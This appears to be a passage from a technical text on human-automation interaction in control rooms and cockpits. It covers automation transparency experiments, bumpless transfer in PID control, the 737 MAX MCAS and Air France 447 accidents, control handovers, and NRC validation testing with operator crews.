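Digital control rooms have given operators new ways to make these errors. *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) lists selecting "auto" or "manual" by mistake and acting on the wrong module of the correct screen. Operators can also misunderstand automatic changes to alarm settings. If the tank's low-level alarm moves from 50 to 20 percent during start-up, a silent alarm no longer means that the level is above 50 percent.

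The Asiana crash shows that a correct label in a corner of the display may not be enough. Designers can reduce mode confusion by using fewer modes, displaying different quantities in different formats, and making mode changes that nobody commanded stand out more than those the operator requested. Airlines also have pilots read mode changes aloud, which gives the second pilot a chance to notice an unexpected one.

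### Testing transparency with nuclear crews

Three experiments at Norway's Halden Reactor Project tested whether nuclear operators perform better when they can see more of what the automation is doing (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*). All three used licensed operating crews and a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of the whole plant.

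The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as interlocks, controllers, protective devices, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. With the conventional displays, crews had to infer from the state of the plant what the automation was doing. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the affected components and added detailed displays for controllers and programs, as well as verbal messages.

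The third experiment, in 2009, used an automatic agent, which is software that works toward a goal largely by itself. The agent ran the procedures for taking the reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators stepped in when something failed. In the transparent version, separate displays showed which part of a sequence was running, what the agent had done, what it would do next, and any alerts.

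van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, compare the effects of transparency in the three experiments. Situation awareness in the table means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow.

| Measure | Experiments 1 and 2: components | Experiment 3: agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
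| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1; better in experiment 2 | No difference |

The evidence from the first experiment is weaker than the table suggests. Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, appear to describe the same two experiments. They found a clear effect on the joint performance of crew and automation only in the second experiment, while the first showed what changes the display needed. The more favourable view of the first experiment seems to come from Skraaning and Jamieson's later analysis.

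The content of the messages may explain part of the difference. In the first experiment, the messages told crews which equipment had failed. In the second, some messages also explained why, and operators who received these explanations rated their situation awareness higher. However, self-ratings may partly measure confidence. In another experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved participants' answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness.

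Researchers have offered several explanations for the third result. One is that the operators had to watch both the plant and the agent, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant, which fits the finding that they detected fewer deviations. According to Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the operators were also unfamiliar with automation that ran a whole plant. The experiment was complicated because it also varied the overview displays, the difficulty of the scenarios, and how the crew divided its work among several reactors.

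Alternatively, the agent may have done so much that operators lost track of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning identified 17 probable cases of this in the data. After experts examined them, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. This makes divided attention a more plausible explanation but does not prove it.

The third experiment differed from the others in both the type of automation and the placement of much of the information, so its results do not establish whether transparency helps less with agents or the displays were in the wrong place. Another experiment could separate these explanations by showing the agent's current and next steps on the displays crews already use to monitor the plant. Until then, designers have good reason to avoid giving an agent a separate screen that draws attention away from the plant.

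Halden's newer experiments test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor. They cover systemic failures, such as automation that hides a fault or keeps running toward its goal without detecting that equipment has broken, and ways to help operators handle these failures.

### The most widely used model of transparency

Many designers of transparent displays start from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It divides information about an agent into three levels. For the water tank, they might look like this:

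1. **Status and goals:** "Level 62 percent, raising it to 70."
2. **Reasoning:** "Demand will rise at 2 pm, and the supply pump cannot meet it alone."
3. **Projection and uncertainty:** "Level will reach 70 percent in 12 minutes, with a 5 percent chance of passing 80."

The levels are cumulative, so a display at the third level also includes the first two. The model is a convenient checklist, but the evidence that each added level improves performance is weak. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the attempts to validate the model. Task performance and trust improved as the model predicts, but not consistently. Effects on workload were mostly weak or confined to parts of the workload scale, and few experiments measured situation awareness.

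Teams also built the levels differently. Some displays put information from one level in another, or repeated it at several levels, so "level 2" differed between experiments. Skraaning and colleagues add that a baseline condition without the transparency display would have made the tests stronger, and conclude that it was too early to accept the model as validated. They are not neutral, because they have their own approach to transparency, but a separate review by Bhaskara and colleagues found the same inconsistencies.

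Transparency in general has better support than the SAT model. Of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, eight used the model and the rest drew on other ideas. The benefit of transparency was clearest when people had to accept or reject an agent's proposals. In several of these experiments, more transparency helped participants accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none found a higher workload. Results were moderately positive when people supervised automation and could step in, and unclear when they only watched.

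Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased mental workload. Participants looked at the display for longer in one and had more text to read in the other. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, often students, and more than half concerned military work. The results may therefore have limited relevance to control-room crews, who know their plant well and may already be able to infer much of what a new display would show them.

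Later experiments with ships suggest that explanations take time to absorb. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. A few extra seconds could use up most of the time a pilot has near the ground, though they matter little on a ship with ten minutes to turn.

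Operators can receive some explanation before they start work. In one of two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants used an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship simulator. Telling them beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more often and perform better. This approach adds nothing to the display, but operators have to remember the explanation when they need it.

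Another option is to let operators choose how much they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the level brought no further improvement over a fixed setting. This favours a well-chosen standard display, which also gives everyone in a crew the same information.

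Learned controllers are harder to explain to operators. Skraaning and colleagues suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale for otherwise opaque automation. But a rationale produced after the fact, including one written by a language model, can be persuasive and still be wrong about what caused the action. Operators can check some parts of a display against the plant, such as the target and the predicted level, so for an opaque controller those parts deserve more weight than the stated reasons.

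### What nuclear reviewers look for

The NRC's main guidance on control-room displays is NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. The ninth of the 15 sections in Revision 4 covers automation systems, and others cover alarms, computer-based procedures, and soft (on-screen) controls. The topics of the NRC-sponsored research behind the automation guidelines included displays, modes, levels of automation, and the management of errors and failures.

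Reviewers can apply the guidelines to a finished display or to a designer's style guide for a particular plant. Correcting the style guide takes less work, because one rule, such as "show the measured valve position beside the commanded one", can fix hundreds of faceplates before anyone builds them. But a display can follow every guideline and still overload a crew, particularly when several systems need attention at once, so checking compliance cannot replace a test with real operators.

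NUREG-0700 also covers failures of the displays and control equipment. In *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025) describe the research behind this guidance, which the NRC added to Revision 3 in 2020. They drew on standards, experiments, operating experience and past failures of digital systems to work out how displays can help operators detect and manage such problems. For example, if the tank's display freezes at 60 percent, it looks the same as it would if the controller were holding the tank steady at that level. A clock or moving symbol that runs on the same data link would stop too, revealing the problem.

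### Automation designed to work unseen

Some designers hide automation from the operator. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, because the operator seems to act directly on the machine with no automation in between. For example, a car's electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid, and drivers don't need to know how it works. US rules still require a warning lamp that lights when the system has failed.

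Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX to operate unseen by pilots. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS was meant to make it handle like the older models. During manual flight, if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

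Neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving from older 737s mentioned MCAS. Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the warning for another system that adjusts the stabiliser. According to Skraaning and colleagues, internal documents show that the company wanted to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and training. Designers may also have wanted to spare pilots information about a system they were not expected to operate.

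That choice depended on MCAS never needing human help, yet MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

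The Lion Air pilots could see and hear the automation acting, because large wheels beside their seats turn whenever the stabiliser moves. But the autopilot and the speed trim system turn the same wheels, so the pilots could not tell from the movement that MCAS was the cause. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. The crew would have had to notice an MCAS light among these, though it could at least have given them a name for the problem.

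After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and referred pilots to an existing procedure for switching off the electric stabiliser motor. Knowing about MCAS did not give the Ethiopian crew enough control over it. They switched off the motor but were flying too fast to turn the trim wheels by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In November 2020, US regulators approved changes that made MCAS more visible and less powerful. It now compares the two sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Every aircraft must have a working alert for sensor disagreement. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots practise responding to its failure in a simulator.

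## Transferring control between the controller and a person

The Ethiopian Airlines crew took the stabiliser away from MCAS but could not move it themselves. A transfer succeeds only if whoever receives control can then operate the machine. Control changes hands in four ways, and each has its own conditions. The table gives them for the water tank:

| Transfer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
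| Person to controller | The plant is within the operating envelope, the sensors agree, and the setpoint is the one the operator wants | The valve does not jump | The display confirms the new mode, and the operator watches the first few moves |
| Planned return to the person | The operator knows the valve's position and what the controller is correcting for | Manual control starts from the controller's last command | The operator can hold the level by hand |
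| Return forced by a failure | The operator has practised the takeover, and manual control works without the failed part | A distinct alarm sounds, and the valve stays put or moves to a safe position | The display names the failure, and the operator has time to act |
| Between two people or control stations | Both people know the state of the plant, and both stations have the same settings | One side offers control and the other accepts it | Only one side can act, and both know which |

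An operator who is unsure can postpone a planned transfer, but a forced return of control to the operator can happen at any moment, so the training, alarm and manual controls must always be ready.

### Bumpless transfer

A bumpless transfer is a change of control that causes no jump in the output to the machine. To achieve it, engineers have to deal with the controller's memory. The output of a proportional-integral controller, which is a PID controller without the third term, is

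output = Kp × error + I

The error is the setpoint minus the level. The gain, Kp, sets how strongly the valve responds to the error, and the integral term, I, builds up as long as an error persists.

Suppose the tank's setpoint is 60 percent, the level is 57, and an operator is holding the valve at 62 percent by hand. The error is 3. With Kp = 2, the proportional part of the output is 6. For the valve to stay at 62 when the operator switches to automatic, the integral term must supply the rest:

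I = manual output − Kp × error = 62 − 2 × 3 = 56

If the integral term, I, is still 40 from the last time the controller ran, the output is 6 + 40 = 46, and the valve closes by 16 points when the level is already too low.

The controller eventually corrects this, but the level falls first. In an example with invented numbers, the integral term I grows by 0.4 points a minute for each point of error, each point of valve opening changes the level by 0.15 points a minute, and the plant uses exactly as much water as the valve admits at 62 percent. The level then falls for almost 4 minutes, to about 53 percent, before the controller has reopened the valve to 62 percent. If the integral term had started at 56, the level would have begun to rise towards the setpoint straight away.

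The usual remedy is output tracking. While the operator has manual control, the controller recalculates the integral term as I = manual output − Kp × error in every cycle. If the operator opens the valve to 70 percent and the level rises to 59, the error is 1 and I becomes 68. The controller's output is then 2 + 68 = 70, so the operator can switch to automatic at any moment without a jump in the output. Without tracking, the integral term would keep building up in manual mode. An error of 3 points lasting an hour would add 72 points to it, even though the controller was not moving the valve.

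Output tracking does not correct a wrong setpoint. Suppose the setpoint was left at 80 percent. The error is 23, so tracking sets the integral term I to 62 − 46 = 16, and the valve stays at 62 when the operator switches to automatic. But the integral term then grows by about 9 points a minute, and the controller starts filling the tank toward 80 percent instead of 60. Some controllers therefore also use setpoint tracking, which keeps the setpoint equal to the measured level during manual control. The controller then starts by holding the tank at 57 percent, and the operator has to remember to enter 60.

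When control switches from automatic to manual, the manual command must start from the controller's last output. Software can copy that value, but on an old panel with a separate knob, the operator had to turn the knob to match the output meter before switching.

Starting manual control at the controller's last output can cause trouble if the controller was in the middle of a correction. Suppose the level is steady at 57 percent with the valve at 62 percent, and the operator raises the setpoint to 71. The proportional part jumps by 28, so the valve opens to 90 percent. If the operator switches to manual at that moment, the transfer is smooth, but nothing will close the valve again as the tank fills. The level rises by 4.2 points a minute and passes 90 percent in about 8 minutes. The operator needs to know that the tank balances at a valve opening of 62 percent, but the faceplate shows 90.

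A controller that supplies another controller's setpoint also has to track manual changes to it. If an operator disconnects the tank's PID controller from the optimising controller and enters the level setpoint by hand, the optimising controller has to track that setpoint, or the setpoint may jump when the operator reconnects the two.

### The same requirement in an airliner

In an aircraft, the equivalent of the jumping valve is a sudden pitch or roll when the autopilot engages or disengages. The main US rule on this, *Flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1329), covers the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays bars showing the pilot where to steer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one acceptable way to comply in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (AC 25.1329-1C, 2014).

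The rule defines a transient as a disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the weather explains. Engaging the system, changing its mode or disengaging it in normal conditions must cause no more than a minor transient, which is well within pilots' abilities to handle. The rule allows a significant transient when the system disengages in rare conditions or after a failure. Such a transient can reduce safety margins and even injure people on board, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

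Trim does much the same job in an aircraft as the integral term does in the tank. The trim system adjusts the tail so that it carries the steady load and nobody has to keep pushing on the controls. If the aircraft is out of trim, the autopilot must hold a constant force to counter the imbalance. When the autopilot disengages, that force disappears and the nose moves. The FAA therefore expects the autopilot system to alert the crew to a lasting out-of-trim condition before it disengages, a principle the agency calls "bark before bite".

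Aviation has a counterpart to setpoint tracking. If the flight director is off when a pilot engages the autopilot, the FAA wants the autopilot to start in modes that disturb the flight path as little as possible, for example by leveling the wings and holding the current heading. The autopilot may use a heading the pilot selected earlier only if the design includes precautions to ensure that the pilot still wants it.

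Each pilot must have a quick-disengagement button for the autopilot on the control wheel and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. According to the FAA, pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing their grip, but should be unlikely to press it by accident. Designers must also assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage. The FAA accepts several backup methods of disengaging it, such as a switch on the control panel, but not pulling a circuit breaker.

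After the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning that they cannot mistake for any other. The sound continues until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disengagement button again. Autothrottle disengagement requires only a caution, which is a less urgent alert.

A pilot in a hurry may push on the controls without pressing the button that disengages the autopilot. The FAA says the autopilot should disengage when the force clearly shows that the pilot means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft types, a threshold of 25 pounds of force (about 110 newtons) has proved suitable in phases of flight other than the approach.

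The dangerous case is a long push too weak to disengage the autopilot. The autopilot may treat the pilot's force as a disturbance and trim the aircraft against it, just as the tank's integral term builds up unless it is stopped. When the autopilot disengages, the aircraft is badly out of trim. Something similar happened at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The crew of a China Airlines A300 pushed the nose down while the autopilot, in the mode for abandoning a landing, trimmed it up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The rule now forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it, and the FAA gives trim running against the pilot as an example of what to prevent.

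The rule requires for aircraft what bumpless transfer provides in plants, and adds requirements for the button, the warning and the override. One reason for the additions is that an aircraft may need a correction within seconds, whereas a tank's valve can often stay where it is for several minutes while the operator thinks. The rule requires that a malfunction not cause hazardous deviations from the flight path, assuming that the pilot starts to correct them "within a reasonable period of time", but it does not specify how long that is.

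### A forced return on Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and near storms, with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot and autothrottle disengaged. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its final report of July 2012:

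| Time since the autopilot disengaged | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A warning sounds, and the co-pilot in the right seat says he has the controls |
| 2 seconds | The aircraft has rolled 8 degrees to the right without any input from the pilots |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly after the co-pilot pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
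| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds, while the co-pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the ocean |

Everyone on board died, although the engines worked normally and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

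The warning that the autopilot had disengaged worked as intended, and the co-pilot took over at once, but the warning did not indicate why it had disengaged. The flight control computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew's system display showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrottle and of some automatic protections. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

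Other signals made the situation harder to understand. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one stage indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it relied on. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to bring the problem back. The BEA found that he responded at least twice by raising the nose.

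The co-pilots also had no in-flight training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. Both had done an unreliable-speed exercise a few months earlier, but it did not produce a stream of messages. When the autopilot disengaged, the controls also responded differently, particularly in roll.

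The BEA considered the initial surprise natural for any crew. It studied earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed indications in cruise and found that none of the crews had applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Many of those who heard a stall warning had thought it false. This suggests that training and design were at fault as well as two individuals. But the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths. The BEA could explain the co-pilot's first sharp pull by surprise, but it offered only possible reasons why he kept the nose up.

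Courts have also disagreed about the cause. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but the Paris appeals court convicted both on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges did not rule out pilot error but found that the crew had not been sufficiently prepared for such a complex failure. The Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. By then, the crash had led to changes in pilot training and in the rules for airspeed sensors.

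### How long a takeover takes

The takeover time on flight 447 depends on what counts as taking over. The co-pilot announced almost immediately that he had the controls. The crew noticed the loss of speed information after about ten seconds. Neither pilot identified the stall in the remaining four minutes.

The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disengaged. Under the time test for operator actions, a crew that needed ten seconds to notice the fault would have had a comfortable margin. But noticing the fault was only part of the diagnosis, which the crew never completed. Designers who measure only how quickly a pilot takes the controls will therefore underestimate how much time a takeover needs.

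The captain was outside the cockpit and came back 52 seconds after his colleagues first called him, by which time the aircraft was already in a deep stall. The BEA notes that he had not seen the situation develop, which made it very difficult for him to diagnose. An on-call operator who has to take over a plant from another room would have the same problem.

Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. This is only one pilot, but a test pilot would probably respond faster than most airline pilots, so the result is a serious reason to doubt the assumption.

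The BEA points out that pilots in training more or less know which failures to expect, and that a familiar scenario does not startle them. This is another reason simulator times are likely to be too short. Simulator tests used to set a minimum takeover time should include failures that the participants do not expect, and measure the time until they take the right action. The slowest crews matter more than the average, because the machine has to remain safe for them too.

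### Handing over to another person

Pilots use a short spoken exchange to make sure that exactly one of them is flying. In the version commonly taught in the United States, the pilot giving up control says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the first phrase while checking that the other has them. Without this confirmation, one pilot could give up control before the other had taken it, or take control while the other was still flying.

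The pilots of Air France flight 447 did not transfer control clearly. Ninety-two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority for his control stick. His colleague took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. About two minutes later, both were moving their sticks at the same time. The sticks on an A330 are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, and it is more important that they announce each transfer aloud.

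The captain's departure had already left it unclear who was in charge. Before he left, the co-pilot in the right seat briefed the relief pilot on the turbulence, the cloud and the radio contacts while the captain listened. The BEA concluded that the briefing covered the necessary information. But the captain did not say in front of both co-pilots who would replace him, and he left no instructions for crossing the storm zone. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, while the relief pilot had 6,547. After the autopilot disengaged, the relief pilot began to lead, although nobody had formally given him command.

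At a shift handover in a control room, the incoming operator likewise needs the authority to run the plant and enough information to do so. For the water tank, the outgoing operator might explain that the controller has been in manual since three o'clock because one level sensor is drifting, and that a mechanic is working on the outlet pump. A display can show that the controller is in manual, but it may not show why, or what somebody has promised the mechanic. It helps to write these details down, go through the displays together, and have the incoming operator repeat the important points.

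The Piper Alpha disaster shows that leaving information out of a shift handover can be deadly. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on this North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve earlier that day. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people.

Handovers between separate sites can fail because each site waits to hear from another. Flight 447 was due to pass from an air traffic control centre in Brazil to one in Senegal at about 2:20. The Brazilian controller expected Senegal to call if the aircraft did not make contact. The controller in Senegal was waiting for a third centre, in Cape Verde, to report the aircraft's arrival. The first alert went out at 8:22, from Madrid. The late alert did not cause the crash, but it delayed the search by hours. If the receiving centre had been required to confirm every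 transfer, the lack of a confirmation would have alerted controllers.

Remotely operated reactors would add transfers between a distant control room and a local one. Hughes Green and colleagues warn that even small differences between the two sets of displays, such as in colour or terminology, could mislead the receiving crew about the state of the reactor. They also cite a review of other industries that found handoffs between remote and local control particularly difficult. The ships in that review typically used remote piloting in open water, while skilled local crews did most of the work near the shore, where traffic is heavy and conditions change quickly.

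### The wrong lever position at Nogales

Matching displays are not enough for a safe transfer of control if the controls are set differently. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Brief of Accident* (2007) and in *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection.

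The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent used the other to work the drone's camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying:

| Lever position | On the console that flies the drone | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel flows to the engine | The camera's iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel is cut off and the engine stops | The iris is locked |
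| Back | The propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | The iris closes |

The camera operator usually left the lever on the camera console in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot transferred control to the camera console without first moving that lever forward. The lever's setting then took effect and shut off the drone's fuel.

This is the same kind of failure as the tank's jumping valve. The receiving console had kept a setting from its previous job, and the transfer turned that setting into a command. A checklist included matching the levers before the transfer, but the pilot did not use it and later said he had been in a hurry. The procedure also called for a pilot in each seat, with the avionics technician acting as co-pilot, but this did not happen either.

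The pilot's background made the mistake more likely. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed that he had not completed the modules on handover procedures. The instructor who was supposed to be present was in another building.

After the transfer, the pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not realise that its engine had stopped. The ground station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the tone meant a lost satellite connection. The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too, although recorded data later showed it was working. He had the ground transmitter shut down so that the drone would follow its automatic procedure for a lost link, which began with a climb. Without an engine the drone could only descend, and it soon dropped out of radio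 range. The NTSB found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

The checklist was a weak defence because pilots needed it only when something had already gone wrong and they were under pressure. A similar US Coast Guard drone had lost its engine in the same way in July 2004, though that crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, the proposed remedy was to block a transfer when the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. The NTSB could not judge whether this worked because it had not received the design details.

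Blocking the transfer prevents the engine from stopping, but it delays a pilot whose console has frozen and requires a reliable record of where the old levers were. The new console could instead keep sending the old fuel command until the pilot moves its lever to match, which would be equivalent to output tracking. This would avoid the delay, but it would create a new kind of mode confusion unless the display clearly showed that the lever was not yet in control.

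### One source of control for industrial robots

Under a formal rule for industrial robots called single-point control, only one source at a time can start the robot moving, and no other source can override that source. When a technician stands beside a robot arm and teaches it a new movement with a handheld control unit, single-point control blocks commands from the factory's scheduling computer until the technician gives up control. Otherwise, the computer could start the next job and the arm might strike the technician.

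ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, lists single-point-of-control among a robot's safety functions, alongside speed monitoring and the interlock against unwanted restarts. ANSI, the US standards organisation, explains that the switch for choosing a robot's mode should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and that each position should allow only one mode. A technician inside the robot's guarded area can therefore keep the key so that nobody outside can return the robot to automatic mode. An access code can replace the key, but it protects the technician less well if several people know it.

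The companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers complete robot installations, including remote control and work with several robots. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, states that European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

Single-point control would not have prevented the loss of the drone at Nogales, where only one console had control at any moment. It determines whose commands take effect, but tracking or a check of the settings is still needed to make the first command after a transfer safe. The rule also limits who can start a robot, but anyone who sees the arm moving towards a technician can press an emergency stop, whoever has control.

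## Testing the operators and the controller together

At Nogales, the console that took over the drone worked as designed, so a test of that console alone would have found nothing wrong. The engine stopped because the pilot transferred control in a hurry without matching the levers.

A controller can likewise pass all its own tests and still fail when a crew uses it. Suppose the water tank's controller is tested on 1,000 simulated faults in which its two level sensors disagree, and each time it correctly sounds an alarm, leaves the valve where it is and hands control to the operator. Those tests don't show whether an operator with 30 other alarms on the screen will notice this one and know how far to open the valve. Testing an advisory system without its users can also miss harm caused by its advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports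 that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse.

The nuclear industry tests operators and control systems together through integrated system validation. Real crews run a simulated plant with its final displays, procedures and automation, and their performance has to meet set criteria. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) describes what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for in these tests.

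### Scenarios, crews and measures

The company applying for a licence chooses the scenarios, and the NRC expects them to include a wide range of automation failures. Sensors, controllers and communication links should fail in some scenarios, and crews should lose alarms or computer-based procedures in others. Crews should also have to monitor automation that matters to safety, take over from it, and diagnose faults that no procedure fully covers. One example in the guidance is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed.

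Some scenarios should include a burst of work after a quiet period, and some should provoke mistakes to see whether the crew can recover. The NRC warns against favouring scenarios that are familiar, easy to run on the simulator or likely to go well.

The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, with the same range of ages and experience as the plant's future staff. The company must not pick its best crews, or use anyone who works for the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations. Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Testers must have had no part in the design. They also follow a script, because a tester who hopes the design will pass can give a crew hints without meaning to.

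The measures cover the state of the plant, how well operators do their tasks, their workload, and their situation awareness. Evaluators use some of them to decide whether the design passes and others to help explain the result. The criterion for each measure can come from an engineering calculation, an existing system that is known to be acceptable, or expert judgement. The company has to specify the scenarios and criteria in advance so that it can't see a crew take 18 minutes and then decide that 18 minutes is acceptable. The NRC rejects submissions that only promise to work out the method later.

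### One scenario from start to verdict

Take the reactor whose emergency pumps must switch from a storage tank to the water at the bottom of the reactor building. Suppose the plant now has an automatic sequence that makes the switch. After a medium-sized break, an alarm sounds, the sequence starts, and the crew has 20 minutes before the tank runs dry. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

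The test team makes one valve stick partway. The sequence stops and waits, but the display still reads "switchover in progress". To pass, every crew must notice the problem and establish the new flow by hand within 16 minutes of the alarm. The remaining 4 minutes are a margin because, according to the NRC, performance may vary more in real operation than in the test.

The team also records when each crew notices the stalled sequence. It asks the operators what they believed about the valves only after the run, because asking earlier would reveal the failure. A tester plays the technician outside the control room and reports the stuck valve only if somebody asks about it. Six crews take part, and the order of scenarios varies between them.

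| Crew | Noticed the stalled sequence (minutes after the alarm) | Established the new flow (minutes after the alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 |

The average is 13 minutes, and no crew let the tank run dry. The design still fails, because crew 4 missed the limit.

The NRC calls such a result a human engineering discrepancy, and the company must resolve it before the design can be accepted. In the interviews, crews 2, 4 and 6 all said they took "in progress" to mean the valves were still moving, so the problem is unlikely to be one weak crew. The designers change the display to name the step that is waiting, and add an alarm for any step that takes longer than a minute. They also check the plant's other automatic sequences, since the NRC wants companies to consider whether a discrepancy points to a broader problem.

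The team then repeats the scenario with six new crews, because the original six now know about the valve. The new crews take 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 minutes, so the revised design passes this scenario.

### What six crews can prove

Six passes are weak statistical evidence. By the 95 percent standard used for controllers, they rule out only a failure rate above 39 percent, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. A flaw that would defeat 1 crew in 10 has a 53 percent (0.9⁶) chance of going unnoticed. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10 would take 29 crews, all successful, which is more than most plants employ.

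The crews' times are more informative than a count of passes. The second group averaged 10.7 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the 16-minute limit is about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. If the times follow a normal distribution, standard tables for small samples give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of crews would meet the limit. But six crews are too few to show whether the distribution is normal. A crew that completely misunderstands the situation, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did, may take far longer than the other crews' times suggest.

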